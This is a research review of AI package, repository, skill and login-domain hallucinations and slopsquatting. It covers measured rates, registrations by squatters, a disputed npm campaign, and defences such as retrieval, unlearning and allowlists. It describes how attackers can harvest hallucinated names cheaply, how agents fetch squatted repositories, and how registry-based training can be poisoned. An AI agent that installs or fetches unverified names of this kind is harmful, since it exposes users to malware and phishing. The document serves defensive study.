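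The two follow-up questions supplied nearly all the names. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, gave 386,227 names, and only 9,633 (2.5%) came from install commands. Of the names in install commands, 531 didn't exist. The three models wrote 115,200 answers, so at most one in 217 told the user to install a nonexistent package. Ordinary chatbot answers may contain more install commands, because the researchers had instructed the models to write code with as little explanation as possible.

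The wording of the follow-up questions could also produce errors. The researchers asked which packages would help and required the reply to begin with a package name. One of their prompts asks for a simple web server built with a module that comes with Python, which needs no package, but the model wasn't allowed to give that answer.

A model may respond to such a question with the name of a standard module, which PyPI doesn't list. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the Python hallucination rate across eight models was 32.3% when standard modules counted as hallucinations and 24.7% when they didn't. Spracklen and colleagues don't mention excluding standard modules, so their Python rates may include some. If a squatter has already registered a hallucinated name, the name looks real and the measured rate is too low.

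### The 2024 results

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models on Python, 14 of them also on JavaScript, and collected 576,000 code samples. The models gave 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) didn't exist. These included 205,474 different names.

The average hallucination rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones, which anyone can download and run. Rates ranged from 3.6% for GPT-4 Turbo on Python to 35.7% for the smallest CodeLlama model on JavaScript. Lanyado had earlier reported rates four to six times higher for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which shows how much the result depends on test design.

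An attacker needs names that a model will also give to other users. To see how often names recur, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced a hallucinated name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten reruns for 43% of the prompts and in none of them for 39%.

The 43% may overstate how often two users would get the same name, because the reruns used identical wording and real users phrase their questions differently. Temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, may also have mattered. In the main experiment, the open models answered the package questions at a temperature of 0.01, at which a model gives almost the same answer every time. If the reruns used that setting, a name produced by the original question would almost always recur when the question was repeated.

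The 2024 models mostly hallucinated different names, with 81% of the distinct names each coming from only one model. Most of the names were also too unlike real ones for a search for misspellings to find. Of 76,489 distinct Python names, 13.4% were one or two edits from the nearest real package, 37.9% were three to five, and 48.6% were at least six.

### The same prompts in 2026

In April 2026 the independent researcher Aleksandr Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The results below come from the November 2026 version of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*.

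| Model | Share of names that didn't exist | In Python | In JavaScript | Share of answers with at least one such name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of nonexistent names but the lowest share of affected answers. It declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and those answers contained no package names.

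Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are about as accurate as the best commercial models of 2024, but the two experiments don't measure quite the same thing. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements and asked no follow-up questions. GPT-4 Turbo gave about 3.4 names per prompt in 2024, while the 2026 models gave between 0.5 and 0.9. GPT-4 Turbo produced about 13 hallucinated names per 100 prompts, and the newer models produced two to four. Much of that drop must come from asking for fewer names, so the two studies can't show whether models have improved.

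DeepSeek V3.2, a large open model, did about as well as its commercial rivals, but open models in general have not caught up. The eight models in the 2026 study of standard modules, some with fewer than two billion parameters, still had an average hallucination rate of 24.7% on Python. People who run a small model on their own computer probably face much higher rates than those in the table.

In 2024 the average hallucination rate was higher for JavaScript than for Python, but in 2026 every model had a lower rate for JavaScript. Churilov suggests that Python's less regular naming leaves more room for plausible mistakes. The change of method may also be part of the reason, because import names differ from package names much more often in Python than in JavaScript. Churilov removed the mismatches that a public list of about 1,157 import names could identify, but still counted the rarer ones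 as hallucinations.

### Why the first 2026 figures were too high

Earlier versions of Churilov's study gave hallucination rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, but they relied on package lists from 2025 and counted many correct import names as hallucinations. For the November version, Churilov checked the names against the live registries, using two methods for each registry and repeating the checks at least 12 hours later. Churilov also compared each package's creation date with the time of the answer, so that a package registered after the model named it still counted as hallucinated.

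These checks reduced the number of hallucinated mentions from 7,955 to 6,363, a fall of 20%.

| Why a mention no longer counted | Mentions removed |
|---|---|
| It was the correct import name of a real package | 906 |
| The registry would not accept such a name | 305 |
| The package already existed when the model named it | 299 |
| The name's status was unclear, or another reason applied | 82 |

More than half of the correction comes from import names, which Spracklen and colleagues had avoided. The outdated lists account for less than a fifth of it.

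The new rates could still be too low. The program that extracted the names missed some ways of installing packages, such as a file that lists everything a project needs. The models may also have seen the prompts during training, because Spracklen and colleagues published them in January 2025.

### Names that all five models produced

All five models hallucinated 104 names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct names in the study, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 hallucinated mentions (42%). A squatter who could register them would reach users of several companies' models at once. Not all of them are available; four of the npm names, for example, are in a scope that belongs to an organisation.

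Fifty-four of the 104 names are one edit away from a registered package, as in typosquatting. This doesn't show that the model confused those names with the packages, because PyPI alone has about 857,000 names and the match may be with a package that hardly anyone uses. When Churilov allowed two edits, 81 of the 104 names matched a registered package. A better test would measure the distance to popular packages only and compare it with the distance for real names of the same length.

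The shared names are also a selected group, because any name that five models produce independently is likely to be a simple guess or a common error in their training text. By contrast, the 2024 figure of 13.4% within two edits covers all the Python names, including strange ones that a single weak model produced once.

### Repositories

A GitHub repository's address has two parts, the owner's account name and the project's name. People usually remember only the project's name, so an AI assistant asked to download the repository has to supply the owner's.

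In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on ten projects from 2025 that were trending on GitHub and five very popular ones from 2013 to 2018. They asked each model 100 times for the command to download each project. The models could not search the web.

The models answered wrongly in 0.9% of cases for the five old projects and in 92.4% for the ten new ones. In 53 of the 60 combinations of a new project and a model, the model never gave the right owner. The abstract reports "up to 85%" for repositories, which is hard to reconcile with the higher average of 92.4% for new projects.

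Only some of the wrong answers would have been useful to a squatter. In 27% of the 6,000 answers about new projects, the model named a nonexistent account that an outsider could have opened. In most of the others, it named an existing account that had no such project, pointed to an unrelated project or left a placeholder. The 27% is the better figure to compare with rates of hallucinated package names.

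Spira and colleagues attribute the gap between old and new projects to the models' training cutoffs. The models got a new project's owner right only if the project existed before the cutoff. New, popular projects are therefore the worst case, because many people ask for them before the right address is in any model's training data. A squatter can easily find such projects on GitHub's list of trending repositories.

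The 92.4% figure is for models working from memory. Coding assistants can also search the web, and the researchers tested one, Cursor's command-line tool, with several models and phrasings. It got 93.4% of addresses right when it searched first and 99.1% wrong when it didn't. Whether it searched depended on small changes in wording. With Gemini 3 Flash, it searched in 99% of runs when told to clone (download) a project and in 2% when told to print the command for cloning. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it searched more often when told to print the command.

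The researchers also registered the most common wrong address for one project and put a harmless copy of the project there. Six coding assistants each fetched this copy in 7 to 20 of 20 attempts. Models often got this project's address wrong, so these figures don't represent downloads in general.

### Agent skills

Spira and colleagues found similar errors with skills, the instruction files that extend AI agents. They asked the personal assistant OpenClaw ten times to install each of 14 skills from its marketplace, ClawHub. In 127 of the 140 attempts (91%), it requested a name that nobody had registered. For ten of the skills, it did so every time, which explains the abstract's "up to 100%".

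The 91% rate is weak evidence about the other 56,000 or so skills on ClawHub, because the researchers chose these 14 for having names that were likely to cause trouble. Seven of the names contained a word that the assistant tended to drop. The other seven skills had a displayed title that differed from the identifier needed to install them. A random sample would probably give a lower rate.

For skills, the date of the training data matters less. The researchers traced the dropped words to ClawHub's installation guide, which the assistant reads with every request and which repeats one of those words throughout. When they asked models directly without the guide, none of the models made that mistake, though some invented other sources for the skill. The mistake therefore comes partly from the marketplace's description of itself, and it would affect a new model as much as an old one.

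### Login addresses

The best-known test involving domain names is Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, from mid-2025. Netcraft, which detects phishing sites and gets them taken down, asked models of the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. The questions were ordinary, such as a user saying they had lost a bookmark and asking for the right website.

The models gave 131 different hostnames on 97 domains. (For example, login.example.com and www.example.com are two hostnames on one domain.) Of the 97 domains, 64 belonged to the brand. The other 33 (34%) were wrong. Five of these belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive.

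Netcraft's summary gives the 34% as a share of the 131 hostnames, and ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs as Scammers Exploit AI* (2025) repeats it that way. The figure doesn't support Netcraft's conclusion that more than one user in three could end up on a site the brand doesn't own, because the test counted each domain once, however often the models gave it. If a model gives the right address 95 times and five different wrong ones once each, five of the six domains are wrong, but only 5% of the answers are.

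The test also gives only an upper limit, 28, on the number of phantom domains the models produced, because Netcraft counted unregistered domains together with parked and inactive ones.

Netcraft found that the models did worse on credit unions, regional banks and other smaller brands than on global ones, and suggests that the smaller brands appear less often in training data. These brands would also be attractive to phishers, since a small bank's customers have had fewer chances to see the right address elsewhere.

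### Why models produce names that don't exist

The results for new projects and small banks suggest that models hallucinate most about things their training data rarely mentions. Lack of familiarity seems to matter more than date. Spracklen and colleagues split their prompts into older topics and topics that became popular in 2023, and every model did worse on the newer topics. When Churilov repeated the test in 2026 with newer models, they still did worse on the 2023 topics, even though those topics were no longer new. On Stack Overflow questions, the hallucination rate was 3.1% for the 2023 topics and 2.3% for the older ones. Less has been written about packages that became popular in 2023 than about long-established ones, even years later.

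Churilov suggests two reasons why five models from four companies produced the same 104 names, which missing knowledge doesn't explain. Tutorials and documentation may refer to a package by its import name or an informal name, and every company trains on much the same public text. Models may also apply a naming convention to packages that don't follow it. Lanyado found a wrong install command in a real project's instructions, which shows how such an error can get into public text.

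Randomness seems to play a smaller part. At temperatures between 0 and 1, the OpenAI models in the 2024 study hallucinated only slightly more as the temperature rose, and the rate climbed steeply only above 1. Restricting the models to their most likely next words slightly raised the rate on average, though it should have removed many hallucinated names if they came mostly from chance. In many cases, then, the wrong name must be the model's most likely output.

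Some hallucinations are mix-ups between programming languages, and 8.7% of the hallucinated Python names were real packages on npm. Only 133 of the 76,489 names had existed on PyPI between 2020 and 2022 and later disappeared, so deleted packages explain very few of the hallucinations.

When asked to list packages, models can also give names that they would reject if asked about them directly. Spracklen and colleagues showed four models a mix of real and hallucinated names and asked whether each was a valid package. Three of the four recognised their own hallucinated names more than 75% of the time. Requiring some replies to begin with a package name can only have made the models more likely to give names they would otherwise reject.

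### How closely the prompts resemble real use

The choice of prompts can affect the hallucination rate more than the choice of model. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested coding models run locally and found rates of 0% to 10% on routine requests, but 40% to 73% on prompts they had written to elicit invented names. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), which extends the standard experiment to Rust, describes HFuzzer, a tool that automates the search for such prompts by generating varied coding tasks. It finds more distinct hallucinated names than an earlier method. These studies help identify names that an attacker might find, but their rates can't predict how often an ordinary user will see invented names.

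Spracklen and colleagues meant their prompts to represent everyday questions, but they do so unevenly. Half were the most upvoted Stack Overflow questions on each topic, so models have probably seen many good answers to them. The other half came from descriptions of individual packages, so nearly every prompt called for a package, sometimes an obscure one.

Most of the 2024 models hallucinated more on the Stack Overflow questions, while all five 2026 models hallucinated more on the model-written prompts. Churilov thinks that artificial prompts are less like the models' training data. That doesn't explain the 2024 pattern, which may come from the follow-up questions. Many Stack Overflow questions need no package, and a model that must name one anyway is more likely to make it up.

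Much of the work that coding agents do needs no new package. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that coding agents had proposed to software projects. Of these, 29.5% imported a library, but only 1.3% added a new one to the project. If each of those additions involved one package and 5% of the names were hallucinated, about one change in 1,500 would contain a hallucinated name. This is a rough illustration, and the rate could be too high because an agent that gets an error message can look for the right name before proposing the change.

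The rate could also understate the danger, because an agent may install a malicious package while it works and leave no trace of it in the final change. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) point out in a later article, *Package Hallucinations*, that with tens of millions of code completions a day, even a rate of a fraction of a percent would produce tens of thousands of hallucinated names daily. How many of those would lead to an installation depends on whether a person or an agent runs the command, which none of these experiments measured for ordinary users.

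## Registrations of hallucinated names by outsiders

Researchers can often show from the dates that a model hallucinated a name before anyone registered it, but they can rarely show that the registrant got the name from a model. The registrant might be a developer who independently thought of the same sensible name, a squatter working from a list of misspellings, or a researcher like those who registered huggingface-cli and react-codeshift.

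### A list that became public by accident

On 29 April 2026 Churilov sent PyPI's security team and the security company Socket a list of the names that all five tested models had hallucinated, to give them time to act before anything became public. The next day Churilov accidentally put the whole list in a public code repository and an open archive. It stayed there until 7 November, and a stranger copied the repository in July.

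*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* uses this accident as a natural experiment. If attackers look for such lists, they should have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished ones. Churilov wrote down the groups and the main test before checking any registry. The plan was in a private repository, however, so there is only Churilov's word for its date.

The published group is the 104 names that remained on the list after the November corrections. The unpublished group is the other 2,178 hallucinated names, each produced by one to four of the models. The main test used only the 128 unpublished names that four models had produced, because they are most like the published ones. It compared published and unpublished names of similar length that the models had produced about equally often. Names with no match in the other group were dropped, which left 87 published and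 101 unpublished.

| Comparison | Published names that somebody registered | Unpublished names that somebody registered |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, matched names | 0 of 87 | 2 of 101 (2.0%) |
| All hallucinated names | 1 of 104 (1.0%) | 24 of 2,178 (1.1%) |

In the main test, the registration rate was 2.0 percentage points lower for the published names than for the comparison names (95% interval from 6.9 points lower to 2.5 points higher). There is no sign that publication attracted registrations, but the test was weak. By Churilov's calculation, it had a good chance of detecting an effect only if publication had raised the rate from 1% to about 10.5%. If publication had tripled the rate from 1% to 3%, there would still have been a 7% chance of no registrations among 87 names.

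The actual statistical power was even lower, because outsiders couldn't have registered many of the published names. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its naming rules and list of banned names left 41 of the disclosed names available, and Socket found 12 available names on npm. At most 53 of the 104 names were therefore available. At a 3% registration rate, the chance of no registrations among 53 names is 20%. Some of the unpublished names must also have been unavailable, but nobody has counted them.

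Few people may have seen the list, as the archive had 20 downloads and Churilov knows of one copy of the repository. Thirteen of the names were easier to find because earlier versions of the paper had printed them. Somebody registered one of these 13 names 47 days after it appeared in print, but nobody registered any of the 91 that were only in the list. One registration is too few to show that printing a name matters, and the package contained no code. The main test leaves out this name, the only published one that anybody registered, because the matching had excluded it.

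The experiment can show only whether publishing a list attracts registrants. Attackers don't need the list, because they can ask the same models the same questions. Churilov's queries cost about $1,160 and produced 2,282 hallucinated names, about 50 cents each. Attackers who had run such queries themselves would have registered published and unpublished names alike, and the comparison would have shown no difference.

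### What the registrants uploaded

Outsiders registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%, within about six months. For the unpublished names, the median time to registration was 89 days from the day the list became public. Of the 24 unpublished names that somebody registered:

- 22 now belong to packages whose contents Churilov didn't inspect.
- One belongs to an empty package that its publisher describes as a reservation of the name.
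- One held malware, which npm removed.

The malicious package is the only confirmed attack in the data. If many of the 22 uninspected packages were malicious, the registries would probably have removed some of them by November, though the malicious fake jellyfish package stayed on PyPI for almost a year. The count may miss attacks on PyPI, because a malicious package that PyPI has deleted no longer has a creation date to compare with the model's answer.

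The 1.1% doesn't measure slopsquatting, because developers also register sensible names for ordinary reasons, and a name plausible enough for a model to produce will often appeal to a person too. To separate slopsquatting from ordinary registration, a researcher would need a set of equally plausible names that no model had produced, and a count of how many were registered over the same six months. Churilov compared hallucinated names only with each other. Even the malicious package may be an ordinary typosquat whose name a model also hallucinated.

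The models also suggested at least 23 names that had been used for malware before the experiment. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced the packages with placeholders, so nobody else can publish under those names. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages are gone and the malware records date from before 2026.

This overlap has two likely explanations, neither of which requires an attacker to have consulted a model. Typosquatters choose names close to popular ones, and models make similar mistakes. The models may also have learned the names from instructions or security reports that mention them. In either case, the models still suggest the names after the registries have removed the malware. On PyPI, a new attacker could then register such a name unless an administrator has banned it.

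### Phantom domains and the phishers who registered them

The largest study of phantom domains is Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, from June 2026. The researchers wrote a program that gathered information on the products and portals of 913 brands and generated 685,339 prompts about them. They gave the prompts to two small, cheap models released in April and June 2025, at three temperature settings, and collected 2.1 million different web addresses. Of these, 809,455 (37%) didn't resolve. The researchers reduced the unresolved addresses to their parent domains, put about 250,000 unregistered domains on a watchlist, and checked new registrations against it.

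The 37% doesn't measure how often ordinary users get a wrong address, because Unit 42 designed the prompts to exploit known weaknesses of models, such as their tendency to accept a false premise. In one prompt, Unit 42 asked for the billing portal of a postal service's online marketplace, and a model that assumes the portal exists will supply an address.

The figure of 250,000 domains conflicts with Unit 42's own breakdown of the unresolved addresses:

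| Unit 42's description | Share of unresolved addresses |
|---|---|
| Invented page on a registered domain | 49.7% |
| Invented subdomain of a registered domain | 39.5% |
| Domain that is itself unregistered | 10.8%, or about 87,630 |

Each web address has exactly one parent domain, so 87,630 addresses with unregistered parents can yield at most 87,630 unregistered domains, and fewer if any domain appears twice. The top row is also odd, because a domain lookup ignores the page part of an address, so an invented page on a working site would still resolve.

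Unit 42 may have sorted the addresses by their form rather than by whether the parent domain had an owner. One domain was unregistered when the hallucinated addresses for it included a subdomain and a long page path, and a phisher later registered it. If Unit 42 counted such addresses in the top two rows, the 250,000 could be right and the descriptions wrong. Otherwise the true number is at most about a third of that. Unit 42 doesn't explain the difference, so the 250,000 is unconfirmed.

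The models also gave 13,229 addresses (0.61%) that security systems had already flagged as malicious. A model can therefore send a user to a dangerous site today, but this isn't evidence that anyone registered the sites in response to a model. Unit 42 counted addresses, not domains, so one site could account for many of them.

### The six published cases

Unit 42 describes six domains that both its models and real attackers arrived at. It conceals the brands' names.

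| Brand imitated | Added to the name | Days from hallucination to registration | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postal service's marketplace | not disclosed | 23 | phishing for payment details |
| Postal service | -app | 51 | malicious Android app |
| Betting company | -login | 45 | phishing |
| Another betting company | -es | 40 | phishing |
| Regional European bank | empresas ("companies") | 35 | not described |
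| Bank in the United Arab Emirates | business | registered 11 months earlier | phishing for staff logins |

The summary gives a range of 18 to 51 days, but the shortest interval among these cases is 23 days. The interval is also weak evidence of how attackers behave, because it starts on the day Unit 42 happened to query the models. Both models had been available since 2025, so querying them earlier would probably have produced longer lead times.

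The models named five of these domains before somebody registered them, but that does not establish Unit 42's conclusion that attackers are exploiting hallucinations. Where Unit 42 discloses the words added to the brand name, the domains are ordinary combosquats, and phishers were adding words such as "login" to brand names long before language models could suggest them. If the 250,000 figure is right, the watched domains average 274 per brand, so some matches are likely even if no phisher consulted a model.

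The study has no comparison group that could rule this out. Unit 42 could have built an equally long list for each brand from words that squatters commonly add, such as the 179 that Benjamin and colleagues used, and watched both lists over the same months. If phishers registered names from the two lists equally often, the models would have predicted registrations no better than a word list. Unit 42 also doesn't report how many of the watched domains were later registered, or how many of the new owners were harmless, so readers can't calculate the success rate of its predictions.

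Unit 42 treats the Emirati bank case as confirmation that models and attackers come up with the same names. But the attacker registered that domain on 1 April 2025, before one of the two models was released, so the attacker evidently didn't need that model to think of it. The European bank's domain was a re-registration, so the name could already have been in the models' training data.

The marketplace case is the most suggestive. On 8 March 2026 the two models gave 13 addresses on the domain, even at the lowest temperature, and on 31 March an attacker registered it. Files left on the server show that the attacker used an AI coding assistant, whose session logs record work on copying the real shop and writing the code that collected the stolen details. Unit 42 infers that the attacker also got the name from a model. This is a plausible guess, but Unit 42 cites nothing in the logs about the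 choice of name.

Unit 42 also reports no victims who reached a site because a model gave them the address. Phishers who imitate postal services and banks usually send the link by text message or email, and a site built for that purpose would look the same as one built to catch visitors sent by a model. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products that block such domains and lists those products in the study, so it benefits if readers see phantom domains as a new and separate threat.

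### The npm campaign of August 2026

In early August 2026, somebody published nearly 800 malicious packages on npm within about 48 hours. The packages installed remote-control software that could steal data from Windows, Mac and Linux machines. Loupia's (2026) headline, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, presented the campaign as an exploitation of AI hallucinations. If that were right, the campaign would be hundreds of times larger than the single confirmed attack in Churilov's data.

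The claim comes from OpenSourceMalware, the firm that discovered the campaign. Its report, *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, lists 788 packages. The title attributes them to AI slopsquatting, but the text says only that they "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names". The Hacker News (2026) quoted the same sentence from the firm's researcher Paul McCarty. The report analyses the malware in detail but describes no test in which a model produced any of the names.

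Other security firms don't attribute the names to hallucination. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counts 846 packages and finds that many of their names combine recurring terms, such as "bnpl", with other words. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) counts 789 and doesn't mention AI either.

CloudSEK's *TXTBOOK* (2026) identifies where the names came from. It attributes 993 packages to the campaign and finds that they copy the private package names of one company, the Russian bank T-Bank, formerly called Tinkoff. The evidence is of several kinds:

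- 850 of the 993 names begin with prefixes that CloudSEK links to the bank's products and internal tools, and most of the others are generic banking terms.
- 54 names belong to a family of analytics packages, and CloudSEK found paths to internal services in them that an outsider could hardly have guessed.
- The malware looked up the bank's internal package server before it contacted any of the attacker's own.

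A public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2026-12847* (2026), independently lists a package from the campaign with Tinkoff's name in it. All this evidence points to dependency confusion. That explanation also fits OpenSourceMalware's suspicion that the campaign developed from an earlier one in the spring, which OSV's *MAL-2026-5032* (2026) describes as dependency confusion.

None of these firms reports testing whether a model suggests any of the campaign's names. The attacker may have used a model to extend the list, since some runs of names attach one prefix to dozens of ordinary interface parts, such as buttons and menus. A short program could do the same. Either way, the campaign wouldn't be slopsquatting, since a model that has had no access to the bank's private code is unlikely to suggest the bank's internal names.

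CloudSEK has published the full list of names, so anyone could check whether common models produce them by asking a few thousand programming questions, including some about payment software. Unless the models produce the names, the campaign shouldn't count as evidence that attackers use hallucinations.

The campaign does show how quickly an attacker can register large numbers of unclaimed names, whatever their source. npm removed nine of the first ten packages on 1 August, but publishing resumed about a day later. Almost every account held a single package, so closing an account usually removed only one. CloudSEK found no evidence that any of the bank's systems had installed a package.

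## Tests of defences against hallucinated names

Researchers know of only one confirmed attack among the 2,282 names hallucinated by the five models Churilov tested, so they can't test a defence by counting the attacks it stops. Instead, they measure how many nonexistent names a model still produces, or how many suspicious packages a check flags. A low number on either measure can mislead. A model that stops naming packages altogether, for example, has a hallucination rate of zero.

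### Retrieval, self-checking and fine-tuning

In a 2024 study, Spracklen and colleagues tried three ways to make models hallucinate less. Retrieval looks up real packages related to the request and adds them to the prompt. In self-refinement, the model checks its own suggestions and tries again. Fine-tuning trains the model further on answers that contain only real packages.

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* reports tests of retrieval and self-refinement on eight small open models. The researchers asked each model to recommend packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four programming languages. Retrieval lowered the average hallucination rate from 29.7% to 18.1%, but its effect varied by language. The figures below are averages across the eight models.

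| Language | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 36.1% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 11.7% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 13.3% |

Retrieval made seven of the eight models hallucinate JavaScript package names more often, and the researchers suspect a problem with their index of npm packages. The gain for Rust may not be reliable either. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, retrieval cut one model's hallucination rate from 21.9% to 20.0% and slightly raised another's. Retrieval probably helped so little there because the models were writing code. A model that only lists packages can copy names from the retrieved list, while a model writing a program may still use the names it would have produced without retrieval.

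Self-refinement lowered the average to 25.6%. Making the models always choose their most likely next word gave the same average. Results varied widely between models. For Python, self-refinement cut an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's rate from 24.5% to 10.8% but raised a DeepSeek model's from 12.6% to 26.4%. Small models often can't tell which of their own suggestions are wrong.

Every method did much worse when the prompt contained a made-up package name. Hallucination rates rose by up to 45 percentage points, and for Ruby they reached 81% to 95%. Retrieval and self-refinement held up better than methods that only changed how the model's words are selected. A prompt contains such a name whenever a user pastes a wrong one from a tutorial.

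Fine-tuning can reduce hallucinations more than other defences. *PackMonitor* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning brought the rate down to 2.66%. But it can also damage the model. In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on package recommendations. On new prompts of the same kind, the share of nonexistent names fell by 38%. When the researchers asked for install commands instead, two of the three models almost never named a real package. The share of Llama 3.1's programs that used at least one real package fell from 69% to less than 0.1%. The third model, DeepSeek-Coder, still named packages in its code but hallucinated as often as before.

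Liu and colleagues trained on only 50 prompts at a time, and a larger and more varied training set would probably do less harm. Their results still show why a hallucination rate should be reported with a second figure, such as the share of answers that contain a real package.

### Unlearning and model editing

Two methods from 2026 try to change how a model names packages while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, call theirs adaptive unlearning. It works in a loop:

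1. The model answers coding prompts, and a program looks up every package it names in a saved copy of PyPI's list.
2. Further training makes the real names more likely and the nonexistent ones less likely, and it holds the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before.
3. When a prompt stops producing hallucinated names, the model rewords it and the loop starts again.

An early version left out the part of the second step that protects the rest of the text, and the model's coding ability fell badly.

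The method cut one DeepSeek model's hallucination rate from 21.2% to 2.6%, while its average score on four coding benchmarks rose from 67.0% to 68.6%. A larger DeepSeek model's hallucination rate fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but its coding score also fell, from 77.4% to 73.2%. The researchers trained on 20 prompts chosen because they produced many hallucinations, and the 40 test prompts were rewordings of those 20. The results therefore show that the improvement holds when prompts are reworded, but they are weak evidence about other programming tasks.

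Liu and colleagues tested their own method, model editing, on hundreds of new prompts per model. They first find the five parts of the model that most affect its preference for nonexistent names over real ones. They then add a small set of extra weights to those parts, about 731 kilobytes in total, and train only those. The average rates for three open models were:

| What the model had to write | Before editing | After editing |
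|---|---|---|
| A list of packages | 44.2% | 15.3% |
| Install commands | 33.4% | 22.0% |
| A program | 26.2% | 22.8% |

The starting rates are high because the researchers kept only prompts that made a model hallucinate in more than half of its answers. Scores on a coding benchmark mostly changed by less than two percentage points.

Editing helped least with programs, which are what people most often ask coding models to write. This may be partly because the researchers used the unedited model to translate the programs' import names into package names, and that model could add hallucinations of its own. But retrieval for Rust also seemed to help less with programs than with lists of packages, so testing a defence only on lists probably makes it look better than it is.

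Both methods require access to a model's weights and were tested only on models with at most 16 billion parameters. The leading commercial models already have hallucination rates of about 4% to 5%, and the tests don't show how much further the methods would lower them.

### Oracle poisoning

Adaptive unlearning treats PyPI as an oracle, a source assumed to be always right about which names are legitimate. If a squatter registers a hallucinated name before the researchers copy PyPI's list, the name counts as real, and the training makes the model more likely to suggest it. This attack, called oracle poisoning, can leave users worse off than they would be without the training.

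Churilov concludes that the conditions for it exist but are rare, since outsiders registered only about 1% of the hallucinated names. But a squatter who knew that a company used this method could register many more at negligible cost.

Other defences that rely on the registry have the same weakness. A retrieval system that indexes all of PyPI can return a squatter's package, and the squatter writes the description that the system matches against the user's request. *PackMonitor* describes a tool that blocks invalid names as the model writes an install command. The tool can block unregistered names, but a name that a squatter has registered would count as valid.

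Liu and colleagues partly avoid the problem by counting a package as real only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, so a squatter can't make a name valid by registering it later. But the rule also rejects good packages that are newer than the model, and it doesn't help against names squatted earlier. At least ten of the PyPI names in Churilov's data had been used for malware before 2026.

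### Searching before fetching

An agent can look up a name before acting on it. In the repository experiment by Spira and colleagues, searching the web first accounted for nearly all the difference in how often the agent used hallucinated names. But whether the agent searched depended on the user's wording, so an instruction to search may not be enough. The researchers suggest making the download tool block all downloads until the agent has searched.

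Coding tools with live search still make some errors. Park, in *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report for the security company Trend Micro, compared language models with coding agents and with a version of Cursor connected to live search and documentation. The agents produced roughly half as many nonexistent package names as the models alone. Cursor produced fewer still, but it sometimes found the name of a JavaScript tool and listed it as a Python package.

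The comparison probably overstates how much the agents helped. Park tested them only on the ten of 100 tasks on which the models had hallucinated most. Some of those high counts must have been due to chance, so the models would probably also have done better on a second attempt. A language model wrote the tasks, and some told the agent to use libraries that don't exist. In those cases the agent was following its instructions, and the best response would have been to report that it couldn't find the library.

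Search also fails when a hallucinated name is already common online. The hallucinated name react-codeshift had spread to 237 repositories before anyone registered it, so an agent that searched for it would have found many pages with instructions to run it.

### Approval prompts, allowlists and lockfiles

Companies already use several controls on what programmers install, and they can apply the same controls to agents. No experiment on hallucinated names has measured how effective these controls are, but some of their limits are clear from how they work.

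Approval prompts make the agent ask the user before it installs a package. They can be infrequent if they cover only packages new to the project, since few of the changes that coding agents propose add one. But the user sees only a plausible name, and the most natural check, whether the package exists, fails once a squatter has registered it. Prompts also don't work on build servers, where no user is present to answer them.

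An allowlist restricts an agent to installing approved packages. This is the strongest of the three controls, because it blocks a hallucinated name whether or not somebody has registered it. Staff have to review each request for a new package, which takes time, and the protection depends on how well they do it.

A lockfile records the exact version of every package a project uses, usually with a checksum, so that later installations fetch the same files. This protects the packages a project already has, but it doesn't stop an agent from adding a malicious one. Once that package is in the lockfile, every colleague and server that installs from it gets the same malware.

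Park recommends limiting the damage by running an agent's installations in a temporary container or virtual machine that can connect only to approved addresses. This would have stopped the crossenv packages from sending passwords and keys to the attacker. It doesn't help if the malicious package stays in the project's list of requirements and later runs on a server without those restrictions.

### Checking that a name exists

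The most obvious check at installation, asking the registry whether the package exists, adds almost no protection. If nobody has registered the name, the installation would have failed anyway. If a squatter has registered it, the check succeeds and the user installs the squatter's package.

The check is more useful earlier, when somebody is writing code or documentation, because it can keep a wrong name out of a file that other people will copy and run months later, when someone may have registered the name.

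Some tests make existence checks look much better than they are. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) label a name as hallucinated if PyPI has no such package. An existence check gets a perfect score against that label because it uses the same criterion. Hillah and colleagues point this out and treat the score as an upper limit.

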